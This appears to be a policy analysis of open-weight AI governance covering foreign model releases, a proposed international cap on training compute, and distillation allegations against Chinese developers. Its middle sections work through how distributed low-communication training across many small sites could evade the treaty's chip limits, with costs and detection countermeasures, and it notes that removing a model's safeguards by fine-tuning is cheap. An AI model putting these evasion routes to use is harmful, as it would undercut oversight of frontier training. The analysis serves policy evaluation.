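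The size of the model also matters. Most people who wanted to run a model as large as Kimi K3 would have to rent hardware, and a cloud company could refuse them, but someone with a single H100 can run gpt-oss-120b without asking anyone. MacCarthy is therefore more persuasive about the largest models, at least until smaller ones can do the same things.

### When a developer abroad publishes anyway

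All these proposals are hard to apply when a developer outside the United States publishes a model that has failed an American test. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Testers could have examined the model in those eleven days, but they had no power to stop the release.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, makes the most detailed proposal. The government would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests, and American companies could deploy only those. Companies would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned a model to weaken its safeguards. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test. Thomas concedes that a determined user would still get hold of an unregistered foreign model, but he argues that businesses account for most use and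 much of the risk. His argument is plausible for accidents and insecure code but much less so for deliberate attacks.

MacCarthy admits that his ban would not reach foreign servers and companies, and he proposes to fill the gap through cooperation with China. He would make access to the American market depend on passing the tests, partly to give Beijing a reason to cooperate. The threat of losing that access has some force against Moonshot, even though it gives away Kimi K3's weights. The model's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially, so Moonshot could lose income if American cloud companies were unable to offer it.

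*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would also make market access conditional. It notes that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a government review before offering a model to the Chinese public. That review concerns political content, so it is a precedent for screening but not for safety testing. Under the article's ideal arrangement, a neutral international agency would do the testing and every government would accept its findings. Google suggests a less ambitious arrangement in which countries recognise each other's approvals.

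*Test, Standardize, Restrict* accepts that no prohibition can recall weights people have already downloaded. It proposes making the next model harder to build through stricter chip controls and sanctions on companies that distil American models. The chip controls Amodei advocates serve the same purpose. Anthropic's framework has no specific remedy for a failed open-weight model.

Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to align their risk assessments and governments to prepare for misuse that controls fail to prevent. The second half of Anthropic's framework has a similar aim and would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. It also calls for stockpiling respirators for essential workers and patching critical infrastructure faster. These measures would help wherever a model came from. DNA screening looks especially useful,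 because someone with a dangerous model may still have to order the DNA from a company that can refuse.

None of these answers would stop a capable attacker who already had a copy of a published model and the hardware to run it. The strongest control on foreign models would have to come before publication, either by limiting the developer's access to chips or by reaching an agreement with its government.

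### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture". According to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, the charge is that Amodei is using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* adds that only rich companies could afford independent tests, and that customers who lost access to open models would end up buying API access from a company like Anthropic. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes the narrower accusation that Anthropic's campaign against distillation would indirectly remove its main open-weight competitors.

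Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to cutting-edge models. He thinks AI concentrates power mainly because it requires so much compute, and that open weights merely shift that power to whoever has the most chips (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He also wants the rules to leave room for open-weight models.

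The exemptions answer the complaint about startups well, since a ten-person company will not spend $1 billion a year on research. They do not help a large company that publishes models near the frontier, such as Meta. Anthropic's framework judges the risk of a model as its developer deploys it, taking active safeguards into account. A closed developer can therefore make a dangerous model acceptable through controls on its hosted service, but an open-weight developer cannot rely on such controls, so its equally capable model could fail.

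This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also send customers to companies like Anthropic, so the rule could be justified and still profit the company that proposed it. Anthropic says that promising methods for making open-weight models safer may exist, including some from its own research. Unless such safeguards keep working after a model's weights are released, then above some level of capability, a test that applies equally to everyone will favour closed models.

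## The case for an international cap on training, and whether it could be evaded

Testing a model before release only makes sense if the model is safe to build. Some researchers doubt that more capable models are, and they want governments to stop anyone from training them, whether open or closed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the strictest such position and supply a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is mainly concerned with the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

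They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. They think developers are not on track to learn how to control such a system before somebody builds one, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. Open weights are a side issue in this argument, but the treaty would end the release of new open-weight models anywhere near the frontier, because nobody could lawfully train them.

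### What the treaty would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto the coalition's decisions. The main limits are numerical.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Fine-tuning and other later training, including any further training of models older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
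| Any training between 10²² FLOP and these bans | | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of chip memory | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit on pretraining is low by current standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much compute as the limit allows, and Llama 3.1 405B about forty times. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit as of mid-2025. They concede that nobody can stop people from using the ones whose weights are public, so the treaty restricts large modifications instead and leaves small ones legal. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on ten million tokens takes about a four-hundredth of the compute at which monitoring begins, so people could keep removing refusals from existing models without telling anyone.

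A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to hand over its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

The limit on clusters is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners of larger clusters could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, but only in monitored facilities. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

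The treaty would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to train models outside monitored facilities. If the coalition banned a line of research outright, publishing or teaching it would also be illegal. Members could respond to violations with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware, even in countries that never signed.

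### Why its authors think nothing weaker would work

Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so Scher and colleagues want training to stop well before models become dangerous. If someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments will have to police inference as well as training, which is much more intrusive. Open weights make inference harder to police, since people can run a published model on private hardware.

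They also think the cap has to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

A cap on compute would not last long without the restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year:

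$$\text{compute needed after } t \text{ years} = \frac{\text{compute needed today}}{3^{t}}$$

After three years, 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and sixteen H100s would finish the training in about 27 days instead of two years. Eventually home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable. They would rather restrict the people with the skills for frontier research, who they think number only in the thousands or tens of thousands.

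Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a cap the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers, although Scher and colleagues think a private company with superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. They accept that no government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with voluntary disclosures.

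If superintelligence is close and nobody can control it, these burdens are justified and the objections to half-measures are convincing. Someone mainly worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons has much less reason to accept the burdens, since pre-release tests and DNA screening are less burdensome ways to address those dangers. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that the treaty would be sufficient "if implemented today", but Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3, and a treaty signed now would leave that model in circulation.

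### How to train one model at many sites

The treaty assumes that large training runs need large clusters. In conventional training, thousands of chips process different pieces of data and combine their results after every step. The chips need links of 400 gigabits per second or more, so in practice developers have put them in one building that satellites can see.

Low-communication training weakens this assumption. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe the best-known method, which they developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

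1. Each site receives an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy separately for *H* steps.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site starts the next round from the updated model.

With *k* sites, the simplest version of the update is

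$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_i\right)$$

where θ stands for all the model's weights, θᵢ for the weights at site *i* after its *H* steps, and α for the size of the update. If α is 1, the new model is just the average of the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' movement.

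Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters at eight simulated sites that exchanged updates every 500 steps. It predicted text slightly better than a conventionally trained model that used the same compute and communicated 500 times as much. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made predictions only 2.9% worse. Their largest model had 400 million parameters, a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

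Later methods also compress what the sites send. SparseLoCo divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits. This reduces traffic by a factor of 146. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later updates, so little information is lost for good.

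The sites don't need identical hardware either. In a test with a two-billion-parameter model, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) combined faster and slower types of Google chips in one training run without loss of quality. An evader could therefore add old, unregistered chips to newer ones.

### What evasion would cost

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation to estimate whether someone could evade the treaty in this way. Rahman works at MIRI, the institute that proposed the treaty. In the simulated scenario, a well-funded developer has many small sites ("nodes"), each with at most 16 H100-equivalents, and a regulator is actively looking for them. The nodes have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) with a 100-millisecond delay.

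The run can last up to 740 days. If it took longer, a developer who started later with better chips, better methods and more money could overtake it. At today's rate of progress, any run longer than about four and a half months is a poor choice. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow progress without stopping it, which makes runs of two years worthwhile.

The simulation then reduces the compute for losses that a single large cluster would avoid:

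- Copies drift apart between exchanges, which typically wastes 2% to 10%.
- Compressing updates by a factor of 150 wastes about 1%.
- Averaging many copies that have learned from different data is usually the largest loss. Depending on the number of copies and the size of the model, between 15% and 90% of the compute remains useful.
- If a model is too big for one node, several nodes have to hold parts of it and pass intermediate results over the internet. Compressing those results causes a further loss.

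Multiplying these factors gives the amount of compute that would do the same work in one place. A final adjustment accounts for each node's small memory, which forces the evader to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient. The table shows the cheapest way to reach four levels. The GH200 and A100 are other Nvidia chips. The costs cover hardware but not electricity, buildings or staff.

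| Compute reached | Nodes | Model size | Worth after the final adjustment | Hardware cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2, with 16 H100s each | 91 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34, with 16 GH200s each | 160 billion | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625, with 50 A100s each | 250 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706, with 16 H100s each | 180 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

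The first row exceeds the treaty's limit. The second matches the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the fourth matches the one in California's law on frontier AI. Both laws impose duties on developers of large models instead of banning the models.

The last row is much less impressive than it looks. It requires 75,296 H100s at 4,706 addresses, working in pairs because a single node cannot hold the model. They perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, of which the losses from distribution leave 39%, or 10²⁶. The model has only 180 billion parameters, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token it has to process about 235 trillion tokens, fifteen times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Rahman concedes that the largest runs would need more text than anyone has yet assembled from the open web, and the simulation ignores the cost of repeating text. Even without that cost, training so small a model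 for so long leaves only 21% of the value:

$$10^{26} \times 0.21 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25}$$

That equals the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and is about a third of the estimate for GPT-5. The evader would spend almost nine times as much as in the third row for less than twice the result. Rahman considers the final adjustment too harsh for models trained on moderately more text than is efficient, since developers often do this deliberately to make a model cheaper to run. But the last row uses 51 times the efficient amount. Rahman's conclusion that evaders could match current frontier models therefore looks too strong.

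The cost also depends on bandwidth. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps instead of $31 million, and $13 million at 1 Gbps. Latency has little effect, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel.

### What people have trained so far

Nobody has carried out any of the runs in the table. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman knows of is Covenant-72B, which used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, half the treaty's limit. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens using SparseLoCo (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could take part. At least 70 participants did, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. A program excluded bad contributions by testing whether each one improved the model, and participants earned rewards through a public blockchain.

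The model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% to Llama's 65.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 80.6% to Llama's 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and only 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

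This shows that people can train a fairly large model over the internet, but under easier conditions than Rahman assumes. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. By the speeds Rahman lists for that generation, eight of them equal about 18 H100s, so each participant's cluster would have exceeded the treaty's limit on its own. The stated connection speeds were also higher, at up to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. Even at those speeds, 70 seconds seems too short, because a compressed update of about 2 GB would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 Mbps. The actual connections may have been faster.

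Rahman fits the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, including those in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). The estimate in the 10²⁴ FLOP row is quite believable because it involves only two copies of a model slightly larger than Covenant-72B. The 10²⁵ row involves 34 copies, which is a moderate extrapolation. The last row involves 2,353 copies, each split between two nodes, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty at that scale.

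### How a regulator could catch an evader

Splitting a training run across small nodes would still break the draft treaty's rules. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart they are, so the nodes would form an undeclared cluster. But they could be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding anything below 100 may be quite difficult.

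Rahman rates six countermeasures. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried the measures against a real evader.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Yes |
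| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

Chip registries work well against distributed training because it wastes compute and so needs more chips than training on a single cluster. Whistleblower programmes help when a run is spread across hundreds of sites, since these need buyers, installers and technicians, any of whom might report it, especially for a reward. Such programmes are much less of a threat to a two-node run, which a handful of people could manage.

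The memory limit targets chips like the A100, which have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are about as fast as sixteen H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280 GB, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman estimates that a limit of 1,280 GB would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP by about half and require roughly five times as many nodes for equal quality. The draft treaty now includes this limit. It would not affect the first or last row of the cost table, where each node already has sixteen H100s.

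The limit might also become easier to evade if people learned to train a model in separate pieces. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) trained small text models in blocks, so that each worker needed only a few gigabytes of memory, and came close to the quality of ordinary training. Their experiments are far too small to show that this would work at 10²⁴ FLOP.

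Rahman considers financial investigation very well suited to the task but doesn't rate it in the table. People who split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules often get caught, and a private company would likewise find it hard to hide $441 million in chip purchases, though a $1.6 million purchase is much easier to miss.

Rahman rejects caps on internet speed because they would burden everyone and because an evader with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at each site can easily pay for a fast connection. Monitoring traffic is no better, since the 10²⁵ run needs less than 40 Mbps per node and the evader could encrypt the traffic and vary its timing.

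### Rented chips and on-chip checks

An evader could also rent chips instead of buying them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how a developer could divide one run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. A provider might notice regular bursts of data going to the same addresses, but would need information from its competitors to recognise the whole run. The developer could also make the bursts less regular. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes.

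This is a serious weakness in rules that rely on each provider to report its own customers. It would matter less under the treaty, because inspectors would monitor every large cloud facility and report to one body. Kryś and colleagues also point out that low-communication training changes where the compute can be without changing how much a developer needs. Companies with the most chips would keep their advantage, and export controls would still restrict what others could do.

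Chips that reported their own use would make hidden training runs much harder, but none yet exist that a treaty could rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Software can identify AI training from power use and network activity with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Designs for counting operations on the chip include a secure processor that monitors everything going in and out, and thousands of tiny circuits that stop the chip when its licence runs out. The H100 already has counters for finding software faults, but its owner can probably tamper with them.

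Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. But Rahman notes that many existing chips cannot be upgraded to do this. The treaty would therefore depend on inspectors, sales records and informants for several years.

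### Does a cap require control of all computing?

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) rejects "AI" as a useful label for something to govern. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* describes AI as a general function of the worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. The 2025 conference version of *Rethinking AI Governance* concludes that nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing that whole system. He argues that proposals that try are often unworkable or centralise power to an extraordinary degree. On this view, a government could not enforce a cap on training without controlling distributed computing in general.

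The objection is too broad for frontier training as it works today. Large runs need specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A rule that starts at sixteen H100s exempts laptops, phones and almost all office computers. Scher and colleagues admit that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, but a speed threshold can largely substitute for one.

Mueller's point becomes stronger if training keeps requiring less computing power. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the treaty would have to keep lowering its cluster limit until it covered ordinary computers, which would require the kind of control he warns about. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but they would also centralise power, because officials would decide which parts of computer science people may study, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues could reasonably reply that governments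 already restrict nuclear research, but nuclear weapons also require materials that are hard to obtain, while developing a better training method may take only a few researchers and common hardware.

### Whom a cap would stop

A cap would work best against companies that publish open-weight models. Firms such as Meta and Moonshot need investors, staff and large clusters, and they release models because they want people to use them. Publishing a model would also expose a violation, since anyone can count the parameters in the file and test what the model can do. Volunteer projects like Covenant-72B recruit participants in public, so they would be almost as easy to stop.

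A small, secret group could probably exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without anyone noticing. It would gain little at first, because its model would be trained with less compute than DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is free to download. Going well beyond the models already available would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and involve hundreds of sites, which few private groups could manage in secret. People who want to misuse a model would do better to remove the refusals from an existing one, which the treaty would not prevent. Secret training would become a greater risk if researchers kept finding cheaper methods despite the restrictions.

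Governments are the hardest to stop because they can buy chips through their own agencies, put them on military land and punish informants. They could also risk sites with several hundred chips, which would avoid much of the waste that makes the largest runs in Rahman's table so expensive. Under the draft treaty, a short-notice inspection needs the agreement of every member of the governing council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. Each would have to rely on its spies to watch the other, and on the threat of sanctions or force to deter cheating. A government that cheated would have good reason to keep the weights secret, so the treaty could end the supply of new open-weight models while a more powerful closed one remained hidden.

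## What individuals and small organisations can build today

No government has capped training so far, so what a small group can build depends on its money, its skill and how much of other people's work it can reuse. Someone with a few thousand dollars can train a small language model from scratch, but they can get much more for the same money by starting from a published model.

### Training from scratch

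In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step from preparing the text to chatting with the finished model. According to Willison's *nanochat*, training for four hours on eight rented H100s costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold an almost coherent conversation. Training for twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs but could not reliably follow instructions, so these models are useful for little beyond learning how the technology works.

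A more ambitious hobbyist might train a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. That is twenty tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently. The usual formula gives

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

To turn compute into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide it by the work a chip does in an hour and multiply by the hourly rent. At 40% of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, an H100 would need

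$$\frac{5.9 \times 10^{21}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3600} \approx 4{,}100\ \text{hours}$$

Eight H100s would finish in about three weeks.

The rental price is less certain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that transactions averaged that price in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those prices the run would cost between $11,000 and $15,000. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which would make the cost about $12,000. Prices may fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden glut of supply. A less skilled team might get only 20% of the chips' peak speed, which would double both the time and the cost.

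The finished model would be weak, because 140 billion tokens is very little text by current standards. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used about sixty times as much chip time to train the base version of Olmo 3 7B, which is the same size.

Ai2 publishes its training data, code and logs along with the weights, so outsiders can see what it took to make its models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 246,513 H100-hours for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 1.12 million for the 32-billion-parameter one, which would cost about $730,000 and $3.3 million at $2.95 an hour. In *Olmo 3*, a post on Interconnects, people who built the models call the larger one the best base model of its size. The earlier Olmo 2 32B was the first fully open model to beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models, and Ai2 (2025) says it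 cost a third as much to train as comparable models.

A non-profit that can spend a few million dollars on a training run can make a model useful for real work, though well short of the frontier. Volunteers who pool their hardware are somewhat behind. Their largest model, Covenant-72B, took less than half as much compute to train as Olmo 3 32B.

### What a headline figure leaves out

Published training costs usually cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for trial runs, failed runs, synthetic training data and models they never release. Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their total spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much of that spending went into final runs. The table also includes their estimate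 for OpenAI, as well as figures for the Olmo 3 project that price Ai2's H100-hours at $2.95 each.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 project | $25 million | $4.4 million | 17.8% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |

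The figures for companies are rough. Denain and Wu estimate that one MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without the Hailuo family. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending. The Ai2 row excludes 4.9 million chip-hours that the institute used to generate synthetic data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. None of these figures include salaries.

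Even so, the final run is a small part of the total cost. One reason is that training now has more stages, each with its own data and settings to choose. Morrison and colleagues count at least six stages of Olmo 3 that needed their own round of experiments. In an earlier project focused on pretraining, they had spent only about half of their compute on development.

A group with no recipe to follow should expect to pay closer to the larger figure. One that copies Ai2's published recipe can skip many of the experiments, so $4.4 million is a better guide to the cost of repeating the work than to the cost of the original. Denain and Wu looked for a similar saving among companies. If followers learn from leaders, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too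 few to settle it. Borrowed ideas probably could not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, according to another Epoch AI analysis. A follower would still need perhaps three months for a new training run after a leader's method became known, and the leader would move on in the meantime.

### Adapting a released model

Ai2's records also show how much compute it takes to adapt a model. The institute turned each Olmo 3 base model into two versions: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons at length first. The table gives the final run for each version, and the last column shows how long eight H100s would need for the same number of chip-hours.

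| Version | H100-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour | Time on eight H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B Instruct | 4,169 | $12,000 | 22 days |
| 7B Think | 10,046 | $30,000 | 52 days |
| 32B Instruct | 7,128 | $21,000 | 37 days |
| 32B Think | 96,561 | $285,000 | 503 days |

The work in the first row costs almost exactly as much as the hobbyist's run. With $12,000 and three weeks on eight H100s, someone can either train a weak 7-billion-parameter model from scratch or turn a good base model of the same size into a useful assistant. In the second case, somebody else has already paid the $730,000 to train the base model.

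These costs are somewhat too low for someone starting from a purely pretrained model. Morrison and colleagues count one stage of fine-tuning, on worked examples of reasoning, as part of the base model because both versions share it. Experiments add much more, since development took over 91% of the compute in every stage after pretraining, or about ten hours of trials for each hour of a final run. As with pretraining, people who follow a published recipe can avoid much of this.

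Think costs more than Instruct because it depends heavily on reinforcement learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes out attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code.
2. The program marks each attempt.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely.
4. The improved model tries again.

In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Generating them took 87% of the energy used to make 32B Think from the shared base, and the chips that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time because they had to wait for more attempts. Across the Olmo 3 models, reinforcement learning raised scores over the previous stage by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction-following and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning. These gains are useful, but the models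 already had most of their ability before reinforcement learning.

Many people who adapt a model want something much narrower than a new general assistant. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on ten million tokens, for example, costs only about $50 in H100 time. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap, and costs less than teaching it a new skill, because the skills that the safeguards block are already in the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimated in a November 2026 report that the compute needed to remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model would cost a few thousand dollars.

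Starting from published weights saves more as models get larger. At current GPU rental prices, pretraining Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $79 million, more than three times what the whole Olmo 3 project would cost. Ai2 avoided that expense by starting from Meta's weights. It applied its own open recipe for the later stages of training and published the result as Tülu 3 405B.

### Why distillation is cheap

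In reinforcement learning, a model has to find good answers by trial and error, and the only feedback on a long attempt may be a pass or a fail. In distillation, the teacher model has already found the answers, so the student model can learn from every step of a solution without searching for it.

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model with 32 billion parameters on 100,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each, a billion tokens in all. By the usual formula, the training takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 135 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. This would cost about $400, compared with $285,000 for the last stages of training Olmo 3 32B Think. The solutions would cost more than the fine-tuning, at $10,000 for an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

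The student model might not become as good as Olmo 3 32B Think, and the start-up would still need a capable base model. Distillation reduces the cost of the later stages of training much more than the cost of pretraining, which matters for judging what Chinese developers gained from distillation.

### The allegations against Moonshot and others

The most detailed public allegations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

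| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools |

According to Anthropic, the developers bought access through commercial proxy services that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which thousands of unconnected customers would be unlikely to do. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and it covers what the developers collected, not how much their models improved as a result.

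The US government made a further accusation in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the administration believes Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable this way. Kratsios distinguished such covert copying from ordinary distillation, which he called vital to open innovation. The November report from Congress says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

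Some people who know the field well doubt that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think it "can be explained away by distillation". Ball's doubt carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. Nathan Lambert also considers the effect overstated, and thinks distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. He has worked on open models, so he has more reason to want this to be true. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said only that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from the company's GPT models.

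The amount of data supports the doubters. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of output, an invented but plausible figure, the company would have collected 6.8 billion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on over two thousand times as many. A collection of that size could strongly shape a model's habits in coding or tool use, but it could not replace pretraining. Fable's outputs also probably arrived too late to affect anything but the last stages of training, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July.

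Moonshot did not copy everything. A joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that Kimi K3 had significantly weaker cyber abilities than other frontier models. Distillation probably made the model better and cheaper to develop, but Moonshot must also have had a strong base model and people who knew how to train it.

What a model outputs about its identity is poor evidence of whether it was distilled from another model. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. This might be because Z.ai distilled Claude, or because GLM-5 was trained on web pages full of text that Claude had written.

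### How closed providers respond

Anthropic says it is developing classifiers to detect suspicious requests and behavioural "fingerprints" to identify coordinated accounts. It also checks new accounts more strictly, shares information with other developers, and is working on ways to make its models' outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

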